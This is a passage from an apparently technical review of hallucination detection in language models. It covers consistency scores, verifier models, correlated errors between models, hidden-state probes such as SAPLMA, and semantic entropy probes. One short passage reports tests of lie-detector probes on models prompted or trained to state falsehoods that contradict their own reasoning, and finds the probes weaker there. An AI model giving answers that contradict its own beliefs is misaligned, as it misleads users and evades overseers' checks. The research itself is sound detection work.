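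- SelfCheck asks the model whether the chosen answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes". It takes its name from SelfCheckGPT but draws no new samples, so it is closer to P(True).

For each model, they averaged a score over the right answers and over the wrong ones, then compared the resulting 16 pairs of averages with a Wilcoxon test. A low p-value means that a difference this regular would be unlikely if the score did not really differ between the two groups. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. The first p-value in each cell is for right against wrong, and the second is for consistent against inconsistent.

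| Score | TruthfulQA | Wiki-FACTOR | Med-HALT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.899 / <0.001 | 0.039 / <0.001 | <0.001 / <0.001 |
| Entropy | 0.063 / <0.001 | <0.001 / <0.001 | 0.404 / <0.001 |
| Surprisal | 0.782 / 0.025 | 0.231 / 0.003 | 0.003 / 0.008 |
| SelfCheck | 0.065 / <0.001 | 0.001 / 0.058 | 0.003 / <0.001 |

At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the scores differed between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 cases, and between correct and incorrect answers in six. The claim that the scores reflect consistency and "not correctness" is therefore too strong. All six cases are on Wiki-FACTOR and Med-HALT, where many errors are inconsistent and consistency is a usable sign of truth. On TruthfulQA, where most errors are consistent, no score differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers.

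The p-values also don't measure how well a detector works. A tiny difference gives a very low p-value if it goes the same way in all 16 models, while a score can have a useful AUROC for some models and still fail the test. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may predict more than the averages suggest, and that they left out newer detectors. None of the four scores compares sampled answers or reworded questions, so the test provides little direct evidence about semantic entropy, SAC3 or Self-Detection. But those methods measure consistency by design, so the same objection should apply to them at least as strongly.

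### Calling a verifier only for doubtful answers

A second model can help because it may not have learned the same error. SAC3 already included a verifier. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) asked how much a verifier could improve detection and when it is worth the extra computation.

Xue and colleagues first estimated how much information the target's own answers contain. They drew ten answers to each question and had an entailment classifier score every pair from 0 to 1. Semantic entropy and related methods reduce this ten-by-ten table of scores to one number. They instead trained a small graph neural network, which suits data about pairs, to predict from the table whether the answer was false. They took its AUROC on new data as the approximate ceiling for any method of this kind.

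In each of six combinations of model and dataset, the best existing method came close to that ceiling. But the best method varied between combinations, so a user would need labelled answers to pick it. The ceiling is only an estimate, because a different network might extract more. It applies only to repeated answers to one unchanged question, so it doesn't limit what rewording can add.

The ceiling rose clearly when the network also received the entailment scores between the target's answers and a verifier's, and it rose even when the verifier was the weaker model. A weighted average of the disagreement among the target's own answers and the disagreement between the two models did almost as well as the network.

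Calling a large verifier for every question is expensive. If the target has 7 billion parameters and the verifier 70 billion, the check adds about ten times the computation of a self-check. The method therefore has two stages:

1. Draw ten answers from the target and compute D_self, which is one minus their average entailment score.
2. If D_self is below a threshold t₁, accept the answer. If it is above a higher threshold t*, flag it.
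3. Otherwise, draw ten answers from the verifier and compute D_cross, which is one minus the average score between the two models' answers. Flag the answer if D_cross is at least t₂.

The user decides what share of questions may go to the verifier, and that share determines the distance between t₁ and t*. Setting the thresholds requires labelled questions, and Xue and colleagues used 400.

With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the verifier, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.10 on SQuAD, 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Reaching 70% of that gain required calling the verifier on 40% to 49% of questions, and reaching 95% required calling it on 72% to 87%. Reaching 95% therefore saves at most 28% of the calls, although the paper describes this as high performance with very little computation.

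The first threshold creates a more serious problem, because the method skips the verifier when answers are consistent, and a model that keeps repeating an error also gives consistent answers. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was asked who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)" and named Elkie Brooks in nine of ten samples. The right answer is Chris Rea, which the smaller Mixtral model gave all ten times. D_self was 0.183, so with t₁ at 0.2 the method would accept Elkie Brooks without calling the verifier, even though D_cross was 0.922. A user could avoid this by setting t₁ to zero, so that the verifier checks all but the most scattered answers.

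### Adding the disagreement between models

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of the two-stage rule and also checks consistent answers. It uses "aleatoric uncertainty" to mean how much one model's answers vary, and "epistemic uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether that model is the right one to ask.

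Let W be the average similarity among the target's own answers, and B the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. Then

aleatoric = 1 − W, epistemic = W − B, total = (1 − W) + (W − B) = 1 − B.

The epistemic term is large when a model's answers agree with each other much more than with other models' answers. W cancels in the total, leaving the average disagreement between models. This is D_cross averaged over several verifiers.

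The time-zone question, whose right answer is France, illustrates this. Suppose that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same country and 0 otherwise, and that each of three other models gives the same answer every time it is asked.

| Target's answers | Other models' answers | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Russia | France, France, Russia | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
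| Always France | France, France, Russia | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always France | Russia, Russia, France | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always Russia | Russia, Russia, Russia | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France 6, Russia 3, United States 1 | France, France, Russia | 0.54 | −0.04 | 0.50 |

A self-check gives all of the first four cases a score of 0. The total score distinguishes a target model that is wrong when most others are right from one that is right along with them. But it gives the wrong target the same 0.67 as a target that is right when most others are wrong, and it misses errors that all the models share. The epistemic term can be slightly negative when a model's answers vary so much that they agree more with the other models' answers than with each other.

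Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, and ten tasks. The self-check used ten answers from the target. The total used two answers from each of the five models, with the target as one of the five, so both methods generated ten answers. These are the mean AUROCs on six of the tasks:

| Dataset | Self-check | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
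| HotpotQA | 0.582 | 0.733 |
| CoQA | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| NQ-open | 0.676 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.716 | 0.753 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.557 |

The gain on HotpotQA is the most convincing. The gain on CoQA is almost as large, but each model's AUROC there depends on three to seven wrong answers, because the test used 100 questions per dataset and the models got 93% to 97% of CoQA's right.

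A separate test on TriviaQA compared 20 answers from one model with one answer from each of the five models. The five answers gave an AUROC 0.08 to 0.16 higher, depending on the target model, so more samples from one model didn't make up for the lack of answers from other models. The method also improved results on SimpleQA, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

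To study persistent errors directly, the researchers took the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty across all tasks. Among these answers, epistemic uncertainty was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This is the best evidence that other models can reveal errors a self-check misses.

The weak result on TruthfulQA therefore matters, because Ganesh and colleagues found mostly stable errors on that benchmark. Other models barely helped, and AUROC fell for two of the five targets. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA questions have many valid answers, so models can disagree without being wrong. Or the models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training text and repeat them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers have measured shared errors in other ways.

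### How often models share a wrong answer

Using a second model as a verifier relies on different models failing on different questions, or at least giving different wrong answers. Comparing their answers misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer.

If the verifier and the target failed on entirely different questions, every mistake by the verifier would wrongly flag a correct answer from the target. Hamidieh and colleagues found that their epistemic term worked best on datasets where the models got the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72 across datasets). The ideal verifier disagrees with the target exactly when the target is wrong.

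Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used published multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

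Suppose the target gets 100 questions persistently wrong and the verifier gets 70 of them wrong too. At the 60% rate from HELM, the verifier would repeat the target's wrong answer on 42 questions, and comparing their answers would not expose those errors. If the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree on about 23. The number could be lower than 42 for open questions, which allow far more wrong answers. It could also be higher, because the 60% covers all errors, and well-learned misconceptions are probably more widely shared than bad guesses.

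Choosing a verifier from another company helps only a little. On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they shared a developer, after controlling for accuracy. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes overlap more, by about 5 points for each increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy.

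Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because all models pick certain wrong options more often than others. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on what one counts as normal agreement, for example on whether one allows for differences in question difficulty. The choice of baseline matters for explaining the overlap, but a detector misses a shared wrong answer whatever the reason for it, so the raw 60% is more useful for judging detection than the excess over 33%.

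Newer models still share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, with five answers per question from each model. For each pair of models, they took all pairings of answers in which at least one was wrong and computed the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. They compared this with the share expected from the two models' error rates and from how strongly the other 36 models tended toward each question's wrong answers. On the resulting scale, 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means the maximum.

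They also tried to predict which pairs would share errors. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, and they used a compression program to measure how much two models' texts had in common, since texts with shared patterns take up less space when compressed together. After they corrected for how often each character occurs, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 for shared errors and the most dissimilar pairs 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the texts barely predicted shared errors, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139.

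A user could use this measure to choose a verifier without labelled questions. But even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than expected, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing such pairs improves a detector.

Using several verifiers should reduce the risk that all of them repeat the error, but there is little evidence for this. The system by Goel and colleagues checks an answer against those of several models. When it used only Claude 4 Sonnet for the comparison, its F1 score for whole answers fell from 65.1% to 62.0%. The answers under test came from a 2023 dataset, two years older than Claude 4 Sonnet, so even the reduced system compared one model with another. The three-point drop therefore measures what further verifiers add to the first, not the full benefit of a second model.

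*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This result is weaker evidence about factual recall, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 questions, apparently open-ended mathematics problems, and found that all of them failed on 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The effect disappeared on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where some of the 67 models would be right by luck alone. A verifier drawn from these models could not supply the right answer to the 17 questions that all of them failed, but it could still reveal an error by giving a different wrong answer.

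## SAPLMA and other classifiers trained on hidden states with correctness labels

A hidden-state classifier judges a single answer, so in principle it can catch errors that comparing answers misses because every sample, rewording and verifier repeats them. This assumes that hidden states encode whether a statement is correct even when the text the model writes is false.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced an early probe, SAPLMA ("Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations"), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They argue that a model needs some internal record of truth to predict what comes next in a text. For example, a writer is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by saying that this is an old misconception, but is more likely to move on to other planets after "The Earth orbits the sun".

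A model whose hidden states record whether a statement is true could still write falsehoods, because it generates one token at a time and can't take a token back. Azaria and Mitchell gave GPT-4 the opening "Pluto is the smallest", and it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system". Pluto is the second largest dwarf planet. True ways to finish that sentence exist but are harder to find. A false continuation can also be the most probable one because several true continuations split the remaining probability between them.

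### How SAPLMA works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect true and false statements. For most topics, Azaria and Mitchell filled in templates from tables, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". The false version takes its value from another row of the table, such as 34.
2. Run each statement through the model and save the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer. In the models they used, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
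3. Train a small neural network to predict from this list whether the statement is true. The network has three layers, of 256, 128 and 64 units, and outputs a probability.
4. Test the network on a topic that it didn't see in training.

The dataset has 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Leaving one topic out of training prevents the network from succeeding by memorizing facts about that topic. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six left-out topics. About half the statements are true, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

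| Layer (of 32) | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 71.1% |

Accuracy varied widely by topic. With layer 16 of LLaMA 2, it was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the model's training text contains more about cities.

They also trained the same kind of network on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, and it reached only 54% accuracy. The wording of the statements therefore reveals little about whether they are true. Asking OPT whether each statement was true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, also gave 54%, but this is a weak baseline because OPT was poor at following such prompts.

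The probability a model gives a whole sentence is an even less direct guide to truth, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates". SAPLMA gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second a 62% chance. Sentence probability works better when the sentences differ by only one word. OPT gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" about 63 times the probability of the same sentence with "baseball".

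For a fairer comparison on the full dataset, Azaria and Mitchell computed the probability of each statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that". Comparing the two probabilities cancels out the effects of length and rare words. This method was right 55.9% of the time with OPT, against 71.0% for SAPLMA using its best layer.

### From a hidden state to a probability

Many later probes use logistic regression, which is simpler than SAPLMA's network. Let h₁ to h_d be the numbers in the hidden state. The probe has one weight for each number, w₁ to w_d, and a constant b. It computes

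z = w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b, and P(wrong) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and the probe's weights were 2 and 1, with b = −1. For the hidden state (1.2, −0.5), z = 2.4 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.9, so the probability that the answer is wrong is 0.71. For (0.2, −0.4), z = 0.4 − 0.4 − 1 = −1, so the probability is 0.27.

Training uses answers with known labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. If the first answer is wrong, its −ln(p) is 0.34. If it is right, its −ln(p) is −ln(0.29) = 1.24, and training shifts the weights to lower z for hidden states like this one.

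A logistic regression measures how far a hidden state lies along a single direction, given by its weights. SAPLMA's network can combine the hidden state's numbers in more complicated ways. This may improve accuracy, but a flexible classifier can also compute something that the hidden state doesn't plainly encode, or memorize its training examples. To test for memorization, Azaria and Mitchell randomly shuffled the true and false labels. After training, the network matched only 62.5% of the shuffled labels, compared with 86.4% of the real ones, so it couldn't memorize all its training examples.

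Even a logistic regression can overfit, because it has thousands of weights. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) fitted one to 15,090 labelled responses. With default settings, its AUROC was as high as 0.9995 on the training responses but only 0.79 to 0.85 on new ones. Compressing each hidden state to 512 numbers first raised the AUROC on new responses to between 0.88 and 0.89. A stronger penalty on large weights, without compression, did slightly better.

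### Which hidden state to read

Classifiers usually work best on layers near the middle or somewhat later. Azaria and Mitchell attribute this to early layers processing low-level features of the text and the last layer mainly choosing the next token. Rathmayr and colleagues found that reading the last layer instead of one near the middle lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08. The best layer differs between models, so choosing it requires some labelled answers.

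The choice of token can matter more. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on four open models' own answers. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. They call such tokens exact answer tokens and use a language model to find them. The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of two models. The bottom row uses no probe, only the lowest score the model gave any token in the exact answer.

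| What the detector reads | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Hidden state at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hidden state at the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Token scores in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

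The gain from reading the exact answer is large for Mistral, but only 0.02 for Llama 3 on TriviaQA. Locating the answer also improved the detector that uses token scores, from 0.63 to 0.75 for Mistral on TriviaQA. Some of the benefit therefore comes from ignoring irrelevant parts of the response.

The result at the end of the question needs a different explanation. The model hasn't written an answer at that point, so the probe can't be detecting whether the answer is correct. It must be predicting how well the model does on questions of this kind, so Seo and colleagues' objection about question-side shortcuts applies here too.

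In a long response, errors can occur anywhere, so averaging the hidden states over all tokens may work better than picking one token. Rathmayr and colleagues tested this by detecting unfaithfulness in responses based on supplied documents. In all 28 combinations of model and layer, averaging did better than any single token they tried, by at least 0.07.

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, also worked with supplied passages, and labelled LLaMA 2's answers automatically instead of by hand. Their simplest probe, which averages over all 32 layers as well as all tokens, did worse than probes that kept layers and tokens separate. The average may also depend on the length of an answer, because the program pads short answers with zeros to 96 positions. If those zeros count towards the average,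 short answers get smaller values.

A probe takes very little compute to run, whatever its input. In Salehmohamed and colleagues' tests, the probes took less than 7 milliseconds per answer, while generating and checking an answer took about 4.3 seconds. Semantic entropy, by comparison, requires generating about ten extra answers.

### Other people's statements and the model's own

SAPLMA's main test measures how well a probe classifies statements that the model didn't write, but a hallucination detector has to classify the model's own statements. Azaria and Mitchell therefore had OPT write 245 factual claims, which three people checked and found to be true about half the time. The probe's accuracy on these claims fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer.

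The threshold was part of the problem, since the probe classified about 70% of the sentences as true. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71% for the best layer. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76.

The model's own errors are probably harder to detect than the false statements in the dataset. A false statement made with a random value from another row of a table is often absurd, whereas the model assigned its own errors enough probability to generate them. Orgad and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training their probes on the model's own answers, but this requires labeled answers from every model being checked.

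They also examined which kinds of error can be recognized from hidden states. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained a probe to recognize each pattern from the hidden states of the greedy answer alone.

The probe easily recognized questions that produced more than ten different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. It was much worse at recognizing questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. These scores measure how well the probe separates one answer pattern from all the others, not right answers from wrong ones. Still, they suggest that persistent errors produce a weaker signal in the hidden states than guesses do, which limits the main advantage a probe should have over comparing samples.

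### Right answers that the model doesn't generate

If hidden states encode correctness even when the text is wrong, a probe should be able to pick out right answers that the model rarely or never writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this by scoring candidate answers to the same question. Their measure, K, is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. K resembles AUROC, except that both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't affect the ranking.

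The table compares three ways of scoring Gemma 2 9B's answers when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
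| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. K is 3/8 for the generation probability, 5/8 for P(True) and 8/8 for the probe. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, even though the model never generated that answer in 1,000 samples.

Gekhman and colleagues ran the same comparison on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe had a higher K than every score based on the model's output, for all three models and all four types of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples.

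The probe trained on one right and one wrong answer to each question, so it couldn't reduce its loss by recognizing hard questions. This makes the result stronger evidence than an ordinary test would provide.

But ranking answers to one question is easier than detecting errors. In the Volvo example, the probe gave both right answers less than a 50% chance of being right, so a detector with a 50% threshold would flag them along with the wrong ones. A detector also has to rank answers to different questions against each other, which K doesn't measure.

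The practical gain was modest as well. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. The probe apparently detects some knowledge that the model doesn't express, but most of the model's errors remain.

### The negation problem

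In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) doubted that SAPLMA detects truth at all. They rebuilt it for the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA and confirmed that it worked on topics left out of its training. Then they negated statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracy across three late layers. In the last column, the training statements also included the original versions of the test statements and about 550 negated statements about the other topic.

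| Test topic | Original statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Without negations in training, five of the six results were worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18% on the negated facts, so negation did affect this probe's output, but far too little. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probe had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training statements. They also argue that more varied training data wouldn't fully solve this, because a classifier can always pick up a feature that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere.

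Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation that keeps the idea of an internal truth signal. They model a statement's hidden state as

h = m + t·G + t·p·P.

Here m is the average hidden state for the topic, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction G separates true from false statements, whether they are affirmative or negated. The direction P also separates them, but its sign is reversed for negated statements.

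For example, if m is zero, G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 1.5), true affirmative statements have the hidden state (1, 1.5) and false ones (−1, −1.5). A probe trained only on these might use the weights (1, 1.5), which separate them by the widest margin, with scores of 3.25 and −3.25. But a true negated statement has the hidden state (1, −1.5) and scores 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, while a false one scores 1.25. The probe therefore misclassifies every negated statement, although the weights (1, 0) would classify all four kinds correctly.

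Training on equal numbers of both kinds of statement makes it possible to find G. In LLaMA 3 8B, G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The resulting classifier also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on statements in German, though its training data included neither. An earlier reply by Marks and Tegmark had likewise shown that a linear probe trained on affirmative and negated statements could generalize to new topics. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second test, negations made up only about 3% of the training statements, which may be why they helped so little.

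The explanation accounts well for the failure on negation. Its implications for hallucinations are less clear, because the statements were mostly simple facts that the models had probably learned. Bürger and colleagues also detected lies with 94% accuracy, but a model that lies in response to a prompt has access to the right answer, which a hallucinating model may not have.

Later tests found further weaknesses even in detecting lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), including Bürger, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested probes on 13 models trained to give answers that contradicted the beliefs shown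 in their written reasoning. Probes that had worked on models prompted to lie did much worse on these models.

### Transfer to other datasets

Moving to a new kind of question is a bigger change than negation. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, because a probe that ranks answers backwards has still found some signal. A user without labels wouldn't know to reverse that probe's scores, so the reported AUROCs can overstate how well probes transfer in practice.

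Even with this generous measure, the transferred probes rarely did better than the token scores in the exact answer, which need no training. Most exceptions were transfers between similar tasks, such as TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which both require recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode correctness in different ways for different skills.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, found a sharp drop even among factual questions. They trained SAPLMA on a mixture of TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, then tested it on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. Their own method first removes the part of the answer's hidden state that points in the same direction as the question's. If h_A is the hidden state at the end of the answer and h_Q the one at the end of the question, the probe reads

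v = h_A − (h_A·h_Q / |h_Q|²) h_Q.

If h_A = (3, 1) and h_Q = (1, 1), the component of h_A along h_Q is (2, 2), and subtracting it from h_A leaves (1, −1). The table lists AUROCs on BioASQ.

| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on other datasets | Question direction removed, trained on other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.722 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.756 |
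| Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.775 |

Yao and colleagues' method also reads several layers and selects the most informative numbers, so removing the question direction may not account for the whole gain. Clearer evidence comes from a comparison within their method. Giving the probe the question's hidden state as additional input raised its score on the datasets it was trained on, but lowered its score on BioASQ by 0.01 to 0.10 when it was trained on the other datasets. We would expect this if part of a probe's score comes from recognizing types of question that the model finds hard.

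### Reading a different model's hidden states

When used to check a model's answers, all of these methods read the hidden states of the model that wrote them. Two studies from October 2026 instead use a probe that reads the hidden states of a different model, the observer, as it processes the finished text without generating anything. This makes it possible to check text from a commercial model whose hidden states are inaccessible.

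Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, located the hallucinated part of a response using the hidden states of an observer, a model other than the one that wrote the response. Their classifier labels each token as the start of a hallucinated span, the continuation of one, or neither. The starting tokens are hard to find. They make up 2.4% of tokens in text from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, so guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.024. The classifier reached 0.362 when it read SmolLM2's own hidden states and 0.471 when it read those of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) as the observer.

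Gemma 2 is the more capable model, so it might simply have known more. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore also used SmolLM2 to observe the larger Mistral 7B. The best PR-AUC with SmolLM2's hidden states was 0.242, compared with 0.221 with Mistral's own, and guessing would score 0.005. Three of the five classifier designs scored higher with SmolLM2's hidden states, and two scored higher with Mistral's. The test set contained only 57 starting tokens and each classifier was trained once, so the difference could easily be chance. The result still suggests that the hidden states of the model that wrote the text have no large advantage on this task.

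Rathmayr and colleagues score whole responses instead of locating spans. Their observer model reads the source documents, the question and the response, and a probe scores the response from the average of the observer's hidden states over it. With four observers, the AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 on 2,700 responses from six models, including GPT-4. Leaving one of those models' responses out of the training data changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02. Asking the same observers directly whether the response contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73, though with a single, untuned prompt.

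These results concern unfaithfulness, which is probably the easiest case for an observer. The documents contain the evidence, so a model can check the response without information about the writer or even the subject. Gupta and Buscaldi's comparison with Mistral also uses responses from the same collection, RAGTruth. On a factual question with no documents, the observer would need to have learned the fact and, like a verifier model, may share the writer's misconceptions.

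In SAPLMA's main experiment, OPT and LLaMA 2 also read statements they hadn't written. The results show that a model's hidden states can help judge a text, but not that the states of the model that wrote the text are especially useful. Gekhman and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can contain the right answer while writing a wrong one, but they didn't check whether a different model's hidden states would rank the same candidate answers equally well.

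A direct test would use factual questions without documents and train identical probes on the hidden states of the writer and of several observers of similar ability. The most informative questions would be those on which the models have learned different things. If the writer's probe detects the writer's own knowledge, it should predict the writer's errors on these questions better than any observer's probe. If the observers' probes do equally well, the writer's probe is mostly responding to the text, and which model is probed matters only because some models have learned more than others.

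## Semantic entropy probes and other classifiers that avoid sampling or correctness labels

SAPLMA and similar probes need training answers that someone has marked right or wrong, while semantic entropy needs about ten extra sampled answers to every question. Some classifiers avoid one of these requirements, and a few avoid both. They assume a single pass of the model over the text can show how uncertain the model is, or how familiar it is with the question.

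### How a semantic entropy probe works

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Sampling is necessary only for the training questions:

1. The model answers each training question once with greedy decoding, and the program saves a hidden state.
2. The model answers the question ten more times at a temperature of 1, and the program computes the discrete version of semantic entropy from these answers.
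3. A threshold divides the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy class.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the class from the saved hidden state.

For a new question, the probe takes one hidden state as input and outputs the probability that the semantic entropy is high. Neither training nor using the probe requires knowing the right answers.

Let H be the entropy of a question. The threshold is the value that minimizes

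Σ (H − mean of the low class)² + Σ (H − mean of the high class)²,

where each sum covers the questions in its class. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.61 and 2.30 nats. A threshold between 0.33 and 0.90 gives a total of 1.03, and one between 0.90 and 1.61 gives 0.65, the lowest possible. The time-zone question, at 0.90 nats, would therefore count as low even though the model named three different countries. "Low" only means low compared with the other training questions. Splitting the questions into two equal halves worked almost as well.

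Kossen and colleagues read the hidden state either at the last token of the question, before the model generates anything, or at the last token of the answer. Reading it at the question takes less compute and was only slightly less accurate. With short answers, accuracy tended to rise towards the last layers, where the AUROC for predicting high entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95. With sentence-length answers, the best layer was more often in the middle. The best layers for predicting entropy and correctness can differ a lot. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the best were 28 to 32 for entropy and 18 to 22 for correctness.

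Some of this accuracy may come from recognizing the type of question. On BioASQ, even probes on the early layers of Llama 2 7B predicted entropy very well. Kossen and colleagues suspect this is because many BioASQ questions are yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for different answers. Another of their results is harder to explain this way. When they gave the same model a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

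### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Kossen and colleagues then used the probe to detect wrong answers and compared it with a correctness probe trained on the same number of examples. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two performed about equally. The semantic entropy probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.020 below the correctness probe's to 0.028 above it, depending on the model and answer length.

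The semantic entropy probe did better on unfamiliar question sets. The researchers trained each probe on one of four question sets and tested it on the other three. The semantic entropy probe's average advantage ranged from 0.022, for sentence-length answers from Llama 2 70B, to 0.105, for short answers from Mistral 7B. Neither probe matched semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

Semantic entropy probes probably transfer better for two reasons. First, entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world and on how well someone graded the answer. Hidden states predicted entropy more accurately than correctness, which fits this explanation. Second, correctness probes may learn which topics are hard in their training dataset, which doesn't help on other datasets. Training on only one dataset maximizes this problem, so training on a mixture might close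 some of the gap.

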